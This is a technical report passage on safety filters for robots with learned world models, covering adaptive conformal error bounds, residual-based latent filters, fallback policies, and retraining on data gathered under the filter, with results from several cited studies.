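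Recognising the edge of the data is easier than predicting what happens beyond it. Once an imagined path crosses the threshold, its value is negative whatever the world model predicts next, so later prediction errors cannot make it positive. The car experiment supports this, since UNISafe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 even with no random runs and therefore no examples of a collision.

Before relying on the rule, a builder can test it by leaving some recordings out of the training data. For the corridor robot, the builder could remove all the driving on tiles, train the model and the filter on the rest, and then send the robot towards the tiles. The filter should turn the robot back while it is still on carpet. If the filter lets it through, it will probably miss other gaps in the data, including ones the builder does not know about.

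## Correcting the filter from prediction errors during operation

A robot's dynamics can change during operation, for example when it picks up a heavy box or a motor wears. The model can then be wrong even in states that its training data covers. The filter can detect this from the prediction residual, the difference between the predicted and measured states, and respond while the robot is still moving. It can widen its error bound, or stop using the model's predictions and switch to a fallback.

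### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction fixes the error bound before deployment. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every prediction instead. At step t, the bound is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors observed so far. The level α_t starts at the target miss rate α and then follows

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

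where err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 if it did not (a hit). The step size λ sets how fast the bound reacts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, so the next bound is a higher quantile. A hit raises α_t by 0.01, so the next bound is a lower one. The two changes balance when there is one miss for every four hits, which is the target rate of 20 per cent.

For any number of steps T, the method guarantees that

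|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ).

The proof only needs to track α_t. If α_t falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite, so the next step must be a hit and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the bound becomes so small that the next step must be a miss, and α_t falls. Therefore α_t stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and its total change since the start is at most max{α, 1 − α} + λ. The update rule makes this total change equal to λT(α − miss rate), so dividing by λT gives the guarantee.

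For α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 17/T. After 100 steps it is 0.17, so the miss rate may be as high as 37 per cent. After 1,000 steps it is 0.017, so the miss rate may be as high as 21.7 per cent. A robot with a control cycle of 0.1 seconds takes 10 seconds to complete 100 steps and 100 seconds to complete 1,000.

The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from. They may depend on each other, and the filter's own interventions may cause them, so the circular dependence between margin and behaviour does not invalidate the result. A larger λ reacts faster and reduces the allowance, but it also makes the bound swing more. Gibbs and Candès used λ = 0.005 to predict stock-market volatility. With that λ and α = 0.2, the allowance would still be 0.16 after 1,000 steps.

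### What a long-run average permits

The guarantee limits how many misses occur but not when they occur. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the extreme example of a rule that ignores the data and uses the largest possible bound for the first 80 per cent of steps and a bound of zero for the rest. This rule also has a miss rate of at most about 20 per cent, but all its misses fall in one unbroken stretch.

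Adaptive conformal inference responds to the data, but it can respond too late. Suppose the corridor robot has made 100 predictions while cruising, all with errors of at most 0.05 m/s, and α_t is 0.2 when the filter slows the robot near an obstacle and the errors rise to 0.25 m/s. After the first miss, the bound is roughly the 84th percentile of 101 errors. Because 100 of those errors are small, the bound hardly changes. It reaches 0.25 m/s only after the fourth miss, which takes 0.4 seconds. In that time, a robot slowing from 1 m/s can travel nearly 0.4 m.

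A longer record makes the response even slower. With 1,000 cruising errors, the bound stays small through five misses and then becomes infinite. Once the robot is cruising again, α_t returns to near its target, and the same thing can happen at the next obstacle. The overall miss rate can therefore be right even if every approach to an obstacle begins with misses.

Enforcing the average tightly can make individual steps less reliable. If a bound had exactly an 80 per cent chance of covering each error, the number of misses in 10,000 independent steps would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 40. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above keeps the number of misses within 17 of the 20 per cent target, however long the run. If chance produces too few misses, it has to narrow the bound until enough occur.

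*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that any method that forces the miss rate towards its target faster than 1/√T has some such drawback. Slower convergence avoids it, and the paper constructs a slower method that does as well as split conformal prediction on independent data. A builder can also steady the bound by shrinking λ over time, which loosens the guarantee, but a robot that has been running all day would then react slowly to a new floor.

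*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) limits the risk at each step instead of the average risk. Its filter starts with a large margin that the builder already knows is safe, and tests smaller margins as data arrive. At each step, it measures how far the barrier value h falls below its prediction. In the paper's example, which has a risk limit of 10 per cent, each candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. The filter multiplies the score by 1.05 when the shortfall is within that margin and by 0.55 when it is not.

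If the true risk is always at least 10 per cent, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. A candidate that reaches 20 has therefore probably had a risk below 10 per cent at some point. Reaching 20 takes at least 62 steps, plus about 13 more for each exceedance. Since the result concerns past risk, the builder also needs a known limit on how much the risk can rise as the robot's state, action and surroundings change.

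In a simulated maze, adaptive conformal inference exceeded the permitted risk of 30 per cent at some step in 99.5 per cent of runs. The method of Trakas and colleagues never exceeded it, but used larger margins. Its average margin was between 52 and 100 per cent of the largest margin, depending on the settings, compared with 22 per cent for adaptive conformal inference.

### Acting on the worst nearby prediction

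In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal build adaptive conformal inference into a latent safety filter. Their filter does the following in each control cycle:

1. Encode the new camera image and measure the distance between the resulting latent state and the one the world model predicted. This distance is the residual.
2. Add the residual to the record, update α_t and compute the new quantile q.
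3. Predict the latent state that the nominal action would lead to, and form a ball of radius q around it.
4. Search the ball for the lowest safety value V. If this value is not above the threshold, use the fallback policy.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and V is 0.4 at the predicted state and falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction. In a ball of radius 0.5 around that state, the lowest value is 0.3, so the filter allows the action. If the radius is 1.5, the lowest value is 0.1 and the fallback policy acts. For small balls, this is the same kind of margin as in the barrier condition, which requires a surplus of ‖∇h‖ r. The filter searches the ball by gradient descent, which can miss the minimum and so overestimate the lowest value.

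The ball needs a maximum size because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything real. Cao and Bansal set the maximum from calibration runs, as Seo and colleagues did for their alarm threshold. Here α_traj is the share of steps in a run that may exceed the maximum, and α_cal is the share of runs that may exceed that share. The filter starts with the ball at its maximum size, so it is most cautious when it has observed little.

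Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the fraction of steps whose residual exceeds the radius is at most α + α_traj plus the allowance from adaptive conformal inference. In their hardware test, α was 0.2, and α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25. Over the first 100 steps, or about seven seconds, up to 62 per cent of the residuals could therefore exceed the radius, and even this limit is guaranteed with a probability of only 75 per cent.

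The theorem also requires the filtered runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that this condition can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. The residuals may then exceed the maximum radius while the fallback policy is acting, which would make the ball too small. Cao and Bansal describe their filter as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

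A residual measured in latent space can also miss errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter working on a latent state can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards a detail that matters for safety, the residual cannot reveal an error in predicting that detail. Cao and Bansal's encoder receives the predicted latent state as well as the image, which could pull the encoded state towards the prediction and make the residual smaller than the real error.

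### Results on a simulated and a real arm

The simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. They compared their filter with the plain latent filter, UNISafe, and ACoFi, a filter that adapts its threshold. When the world model's only errors were those left over from training, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'.

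They then created mismatches between the model and the simulator. In some runs, they changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds. In others, they delayed the camera images by up to four steps. Their filter had the highest success rate under these mismatches and far fewer failures than the plain latent filter or ACoFi.

UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as failure, had the lowest failure rate under the shifts. But it often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and called the fallback policy repeatedly until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that the ensemble disagreed more in this task than in simpler ones because the arm has more possible actions and touches objects in many ways.

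Cao and Bansal's own filter also left more runs unfinished under the shifts. After an intervention, the nominal controller had to continue from wherever the fallback policy had left the arm, which it had not learned to do. They argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure because the arm can still try again. This holds for their globe and shelf tasks, but someone building a system for an urgent task would have to weigh unfinished runs against failures differently.

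In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the residual-based filter and UNISafe prevented many.

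The filters differed most clearly when the camera images were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second. The best of the other filters then rescued half as many runs as the residual-based filter, so at most 10 of the 20. The old images still looked familiar, which probably explains why UNISafe's ensemble score stayed low. But the arm replayed fixed sequences of actions, so the test could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled or how a nominal controller would have responded to the interventions.

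Searching for the worst state in the ball slowed each control step to about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. This was still within the 67 milliseconds allowed by the arm's control cycle.

### Why a safety critic can agree with itself

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, developed ACoFi, which measures errors in the safety value instead of the latent state. It uses a critic Q(z,u), a network that estimates the safety value of taking action u in latent state z. One step later, the new image gives the next latent state z′, and the filter computes a second estimate:

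R = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), V(z′)}

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and V(z′) is the critic's value for the best action in z′. The error is Q − R when positive and zero otherwise, so only overestimates of safety count. Adaptive conformal inference computes a quantile q from the past errors. The filter allows the next nominal action only if Q is at least q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ, where ε is the safety value the builder wants to maintain.

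Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles, using camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. An unsafe step is one where the learned safety value was negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
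| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi reduced the number of unsafe steps by up to a factor of seven while using the fallback policy only slightly more often. Most of the drop in goals reached came from having a filter at all, since the filter with a fixed threshold also reached few. But the same learned value controls the filter and determines which steps count as unsafe, so if it is wrong, both the filter and the count of unsafe steps are wrong. The guarantee has the same limitation, because it bounds how often the nominal controller's actions lead to a learned value below ε, not how often the car collides.

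A critic trained inside a wrong world model can look consistent because training brings Q and R together for whatever the model predicts. During operation, z′ is the only part of the calculation that comes from the real system, and the filter evaluates it with the same learned value function. If that function gives the unexpected and expected states the same value, the error is zero even if the states are far apart.

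The corridor robot with the heavy box, which braked too late to avoid a collision, shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic assigns 1 to every state from which the model predicts the robot can stop in time, and −1 to every other state.

After one control cycle of braking, the robot is moving slightly faster than predicted and is 0.91 m from the obstacle, but the model still predicts that it can stop in 0.86 m. The critic therefore gives both the predicted and the actual state a value of 1, so ACoFi's error is zero. The error rises only after the third cycle. The slippery-car test produced a similar delay.

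ACoFi can still help when the change in dynamics shows up in the safety value. In another simulation by Huriot and colleagues, the car's speed varied at random around its usual value. Out of about 600 steps, the learned value fell below its threshold on an average of 3.8 with a fixed threshold and 2.0 with ACoFi. ACoFi starts with q = 0, so its first action gets no extra margin. For the next few steps, the record is too short to give a finite quantile with α = 0.2, the value used in this test, so the fallback policy acts.

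### Switching to a fallback that does not use the prediction

A filter can also discard a learned prediction that appears unreliable. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) does this for a car approaching a pedestrian. Ten small neural networks predict where the pedestrian will walk, and the car normally plans around their average prediction. If the predictions differ by more than a calibrated threshold, the car instead avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

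Contreras and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who first walked normally and then ran at the car to force a collision. The car that always used the average prediction collided, while the one that switched did not. With ordinary pedestrians, the switching car got past them in 60 per cent of 20 runs, compared with 70 per cent for the car that always used the prediction. The two-run difference could easily be due to chance. A car that always avoided every place the pedestrian could reach never collided but consistently failed to reach its goal.

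The detector caught 91.3 per cent of the unusual behaviour, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4 per cent. With a larger published predictor, one alarm was enough to flag a whole trajectory, and the detector flagged 91.7 per cent of the unusual trajectories and 13.9 per cent of the ordinary ones.

### Checking the model in flight

An earlier method checks the model directly and retreats if it looks wrong. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, applied it to a quadrotor learning to fly up and down near the floor. A simple equation describes the vertical motion, and a disturbance term covers everything the equation leaves out. They use a bound on this disturbance to compute a safety value V and a safe controller that raises V as fast as possible under the worst-case disturbance.

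An ordinary filter of this kind intervenes only at the edge of the safe set, where V = 0. The filter by Fisac and colleagues also intervenes inside the set when new measurements reduce confidence in the disturbance bound. This helps because the contours of V are nested. If the disturbance bound is correct everywhere on one contour between the vehicle and the edge, the safe controller can keep the vehicle from crossing that contour, even if the model is wrong further out. Intervening earlier leaves more contours between the vehicle and the edge, so the bound is more likely to be correct on at least one of them.

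Checking a whole contour requires the joint probability of the disturbance at many points, which is slow to compute. The experiments therefore used a faster check that offers only a local guarantee. A Gaussian process, updated with each measurement, gives the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over until the probability recovers.

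In one test, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. With the check active, the quadrotor moved away from the disturbed air and avoided it for the rest of the flight. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though it still had the safe controller and a disturbance bound that had been large enough before the fan came on.

In another flight, the check also caught a bad update to the disturbance bound. The quadrotor had replaced its initial, cautious bound with one fitted to only 10 seconds of data, which made the computed safe set too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the new bound, and the safe controller kept the vehicle away from the floor until a better bound could be fitted to 20 seconds of data.

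### What the fallback relies on

The latent filters of Cao and Bansal and of Huriot and colleagues derive the fallback policy from the same world model as the safety value. Adapting the ball or the threshold changes when this policy takes over but not what it does. On a slippery floor, the policy still steers as if the car moved at its old speed. Switching to it early can help by leaving room for such mistakes. Huriot and colleagues state that ACoFi does not certify the fallback policy, which is only the safest one according to the learned value.

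The other fallbacks don't use the learned model, but they rely on other assumptions. Contreras and colleagues assume that they know the car's dynamics and the pedestrian's top speed, so their fallback could fail on an icy road even if the detector worked perfectly. Fisac and colleagues' safe controller works only if more thrust pushes the quadrotor up. It would fail in a system like the earlier one-dimensional example, where the model had the wrong sign for the effect of the command. Trakas and colleagues' method needs a starting margin that is safe in every state but provides no way to find one.

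A fallback can also be learned from demonstrations. *SEVI* (2026) uses a recovery policy that takes over when an action looks too risky or the safety estimate is too uncertain. Training keeps this policy close to corrective actions that people have demonstrated, which reduces extrapolation. But the demonstrations must include the kinds of states in which the recovery policy takes over.

Recovery from states the model has not seen can be much less reliable than a builder expects. In a test reported in *SafeExplorer* (2026), learned recovery policies started from states that a trained controller had driven the robot into. They completed 97 to 100 per cent of the recoveries on two simulated robots, but only 70 to 91 per cent on a third.

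The fallback also needs enough time to act. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a walking robot to a balancing policy when it predicts a fall or its prediction is too uncertain. Under the strongest pushes, the monitor's high-confidence predictions of failure came on average 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften a fall, but a detector that waits for several prediction errors before responding would use up much of it.

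*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that shared faults in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the filter's check on an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. For example, if camera images arrive late, a fallback policy that uses the same camera as the filter also acts on an old view. A separate sensor, such as a bumper switch or a wheel encoder, can reduce this dependence if the fallback can work with that sensor alone.

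A builder can test the filter and its fallback as one system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this by running the complete switching policy from random starting states and counting the runs that fail. If 5 of 200 runs fail, its formula gives an average estimate of about 97 per cent for the probability of a safe run.

A weak fallback may barely affect this figure if the filter rarely uses it. If only 1 run in 20 leads to a handover, 200 runs test the fallback about ten times. Even if all ten recoveries succeed, the fallback could still fail in about a quarter of cases, at the 95 per cent confidence level used earlier. The builder should therefore save the states in which the filter hands over and start many more tests from them, including some with the changed floor, load or camera delay that the filter is supposed to handle.

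## Retraining the model on data gathered under the filter

Widening an error bound or switching to a fallback limits the harm a wrong model can do, but the model stays wrong. To correct it, the builder can retrain it on what the robot recorded while the filter was on. The new model changes the filter, and the new filter changes where the robot goes, so this takes several rounds:

1. Deploy the filter and record each state, the action the robot received and the next state.
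2. Retrain the dynamics model on the old and new data together.
3. Rebuild the filter from the new model.
4. Repeat until the training data match the states and actions that the filtered robot visits.

Tabbara and Sibai note that researchers often assume this loop runs until it converges. Once it has converged, the distribution of states is the same in training and in operation, so standard statistical bounds on a learned function's error apply to the filter. But collecting the data can be expensive and dangerous, because the runs rely on an unfinished filter for safety.

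### Why the robot's own data matter

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of loop for controllers computed from a learned model. They did not study filters, but a filter and its nominal controller together form a policy, so the same reasoning applies.

If the builder trains the model only once, the policy π̂ computed from it satisfies

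J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½(c(π̂) + c(π′)) H ε

J is the expected total discounted cost, and π′ is any comparison policy. ε_oc is how much better π′ does than π̂ inside the model, ε is the model's average error on the training distribution, and H converts prediction error into cost. For each state-action pair, divide how often π visits it by how often it appears in the training data; c(π) is the largest such ratio.

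The problem is that c(π̂) can be large. Suppose slow driving near obstacles makes up 0.1 per cent of the recorded steps but 20 per cent of the filtered robot's steps. Then c(π̂) is at least 200, and a model with a small average error over the recorded steps can still be badly wrong about slow driving.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to take half of each round's new data from a fixed exploration source and half from running the current policy. Retraining uses the data from all rounds. No state and action can then be more than twice as common in the policy's behaviour as in that round's data. In the example, slow driving rises to about 10 per cent of the new data, and the ratio falls from 200 to about 2. For the best policy across all rounds, the bound becomes

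J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c(π′) H (ε_mdl + ε_rgt)

Here ε_oc is an average over the rounds, and ε_mdl is the error of the best available model on all the data. ε_rgt is the extra error from having to choose each model before the next data arrive, and it shrinks towards zero over many rounds with a suitable training method. The factor c(π̂) no longer appears, and the remaining factor, c(π′), is small if the exploration data resemble the behaviour of a good policy.

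The bound is useful for showing which data to collect, but it is too loose to be useful numerically. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total cost cannot exceed 100, but H is 9,900, so an average error of 0.01 adds at least 99 to the bound.

Ross and Bagnell taught a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables to hover. Training the model repeatedly eventually worked well with each of three exploration sources, while training it once worked with only one source in each version of the task. An older method, which used an expert's data only in the first round, improved at first, then plateaued.

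### What the analysis does not promise in the first rounds

The guarantee covers the best policy over all rounds, or a mixture that picks one round's policy at random for each run, but not the policy from any particular round. If a robot crashes in every run of the first 5 rounds and in none of the next 95, the mixture crashes in only 5 per cent of runs, but the early crashes have already happened. The last policy is certain to do well only if the visited states eventually stop changing much from round to round, which Ross and Bagnell do not guarantee.

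During hover training, any run in which the helicopter strayed too far was stopped, because a real helicopter would have needed to recover. On hardware, the builder has to provide that recovery, for example with an independent emergency stop. The analysis also concerns average error, whereas a safety margin has to cover the largest error in a run.

### What a working filter keeps out of the record

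The better a filter works, the fewer dangerous actions the robot records. Once the corridor robot's filter works, the new data contain no fast driving close to obstacles and no collisions. Retraining then improves the model inside the safe boundary but adds little beyond it. If the builder also discards the older data, the retrained model may lose what the earlier one had learned about danger, and the next filter may allow unsafe actions.

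A filter also ties each action to the state. With γ = 1 per second and r = 0.2 m/s, the corridor robot's filter commands u = h − 0.2 whenever it intervenes, so low speed and short distance always occur together. If the robot rolls too fast in these states, the cause could be the motor at low speed or a slippery floor near the obstacle. Both explanations fit the data equally well but give different predictions for fast driving near the obstacle. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about world models, that one trained on only one action in each situation can fit its data without learning what a different action would do.

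Robot demonstrations have a similar bias because most show success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested five pretrained world models on simulated grasping, including grasps that pushed or dropped the object. The best model predicted the object's motion with only 10.4 per cent less error than a baseline that repeated the first frame, and two models did worse than the baseline. Xu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on standard data gave about 80 per cent of failing action sequences a value above 0.5, on a scale where success is 1. Neither study used a safety filter, but a filter similarly removes failures from the data.

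### Recording the missing cases

One remedy is supervised probing, in which the builder tries other actions from familiar states. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a chosen moment on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then retrained the model on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded.

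In the main simulated test, the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent across four retrained models. Where a failure started mattered as much as the failure itself. With equal numbers of failures, the average values of successes and failures differed by 0.124 when the failures came from probing, but by only 0.014 when they came from the policy's ordinary runs. An altered sequence shares its beginning with a successful one, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart.

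Probing also made the model more likely to predict failure. In one retrained model, the share of successful sequences wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31 to 38 per cent, which in a filter would cause more unnecessary interventions. The improvement carried over to two other groups of tasks, but in a third the model still could not distinguish success from failure.

Simulation can supply failures that would damage a real robot. Zhao and colleagues shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps to produce about 62,000 simulated runs. Retraining on a selection of these runs, with two extra training objectives, cut one model's object-motion error by 28 per cent. The error fell by 21 per cent on clips related to failure and 37 per cent on the others, so failures remained harder to predict. The same retraining raised another model's error from 9.6 to 11.6. On real videos of failures, the best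 model's image quality improved by only 0.68 decibels, which is a reduction of roughly 14 per cent in squared pixel error.

*WorldGuide* (2026) combines simulated disturbances, which produce coarse mistakes such as knocked-over objects, with failures of partly trained policies, which lie closer to the boundary between success and failure. The builder should keep successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found that failed grasps helped their model learn how objects respond to contact, while successful grasps were better for learning how a held object stays in place.

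The builder can also record the fallback manoeuvres, which fills the gap in calibration data that *When World Models Lie* warns about. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on a method that learns a safety value, a filter and a fallback policy directly from recorded transitions, without a dynamics model. During training, the fallback policy sometimes takes control even when safety doesn't require it, and the method adds these runs to its safety data.

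When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fallback runs in the training data with ordinary filtered ones, the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 97.7 per cent on a simulated car and from 100 to 83.9 per cent on a simulated point mass that had to brake before a boundary. The mean and spread reported for the point mass over three training runs are consistent with 100 per cent safety in two of them and about 52 per cent in the third. Leaving out fallback data may therefore do no harm in most training runs but sharply reduce safety in an occasional one.

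For the corridor robot, the builder should first gather data on fallback manoeuvres, because the filter is certain to command them. Probing at several speeds in front of a software obstacle would then separate the effects of speed and distance. Simulation is the best source of data on physical collisions, provided the builder checks the simulator's predictions against a few gentle impacts.

### A filter whose permitted region grows

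Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, built the whole loop into a method called Dyna-SAuR. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data. Each round works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on the recorded transitions. Treat a state and action as certain if the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction is below a threshold.
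2. Train a new filter inside the model. It earns 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If a step is unsafe or uncertain, it receives −100 and the imagined run ends.
3. Test the filter in further imagined runs, and keep training until the runs stop getting longer.
4. Train a new controller with the filter on, using both the model and 40,000 steps in the real environment. Its reward falls with the size of the filter's corrections.
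5. Add the new real transitions to the data and start again.

Proposed actions in step 2 come partly from the previous controller and partly from random noise, so the filter learns to correct more than one kind of behaviour. Many imagined runs start shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter most needs training.

A straight boundary separates the actions the filter allows from those it rejects. For example, if the action is a single force between −1 and 1, the filter might allow only forces above 0.5. Training penalises strict boundaries because a filter could otherwise receive its reward by allowing almost nothing.

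The permitted region grows because the controller collects data near the region's edge. After retraining on these data, the networks' predictions agree slightly beyond that edge, so the next filter allows the controller to go further out.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In CartPole, a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a goal near the end of its track, far from the initial data. In Walker, a two-legged body had to move forward without falling or jumping too high.

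| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Action variables | 1 | 6 |
| Initial steps without safety constraints | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failures compared with the other methods | at least 100 times fewer | at least 100 times fewer |
| Task performance among the safe-learning methods | best | level with the best |
| Time to train one filter | 40 minutes | 7 hours |

On CartPole, no training run had more than one failure. A method without any safety mechanism performed better on both tasks but failed far more often. The failure counts exclude any failures in the initial data, which for Walker is as much data as 100 rounds of ordinary collection. On a real robot, collecting this initial data could be the most dangerous part of the process.

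The researchers also checked the models from the first five rounds of a CartPole run against the simulator. Wherever a model counted as certain, its one-step error was below 0.01, and it was also accurate well outside that region. The filter was therefore stricter than necessary and had room to expand.

On Walker, performance stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues name as a limitation that the region the filter permits expands slowly in high-dimensional spaces. A filter that avoids uncertain states also keeps the robot from collecting the data that would reduce the uncertainty. The region's growth then depends on the model generalising slightly beyond its data, which is harder with more dimensions. Eisele and colleagues suggest active exploration, which would bring back some of the risk that the filter removes.

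### Training the controller with the filter on

The controller can also learn to work with its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a controller for a small quadrotor with a predictive filter. They filtered the controller's actions during training, penalised it when the filter corrected them, and started each run from a state the filter could keep safe. In simulation, the share of training steps that broke a constraint fell from 82.8 to 0.22 per cent. The controller's score with the filter on rose from 200 to 214 out of 250.

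But the controller had come to depend on the filter. Its score fell to 31 when the researchers switched the filter off. A controller trained with ten times the penalty for corrections still scored 211 without the filter, although it broke constraints.

Zhang and colleagues removed this kind of training from their method and trained the controller without the filter. On the simulated car, the score with the filter on fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 per cent. They suggest that a controller trained without the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the training data and make it harder to learn a good filter. A new controller trained with the finished filter did nearly as well as the original, so a filter can be reused with a new controller. After rebuilding the filter, the builder should retest the old controller with it, because the controller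 may rely on corrections that the new filter does not make.

### What to redo after each retraining

A new model makes different errors, so the old error bound no longer applies, even if the new model is better on average. The builder can quickly check whether predictions have improved by running the new model on old held-out recordings. But those recordings show how the system behaved under the old filter, so the builder needs new runs under the new filter to set the final margin. Changing the margin shifts the behaviour again, as it does with a fixed model.

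The alarm threshold must also change. If retraining halves the typical ensemble disagreement, an unchanged threshold is twice as high relative to it, and the alarm misses more unfamiliar states. Eisele and colleagues therefore set new thresholds for each model. In a latent filter, retraining the encoder also changes what the latent state's numbers mean, so the builder has to retrain the failure classifier, safety value and fallback policy.

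Calibration data must stay out of training. The nine calibration runs from the start of this report gave a margin of 0.18 m/s for α = 0.2. Suppose the builder adds them to the training data, and the new model halves its errors on them without improving on new runs. The same rule now gives a margin of 0.09 m/s, which is too small, since six of the nine original errors were larger. An alarm threshold set on training data tends to come out too low, because the ensemble agrees unusually well there, and this causes extra false alarms.

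The builder should divide the data into training and calibration sets by whole runs, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and would leak information between the sets. If the builder compares several retrained models and picks the one with the smallest margin, that margin may be small partly by luck, so the builder should compute the final margin on fresh runs. After each round, the builder can add the calibration runs to the training data for the next model, which then needs new calibration runs.
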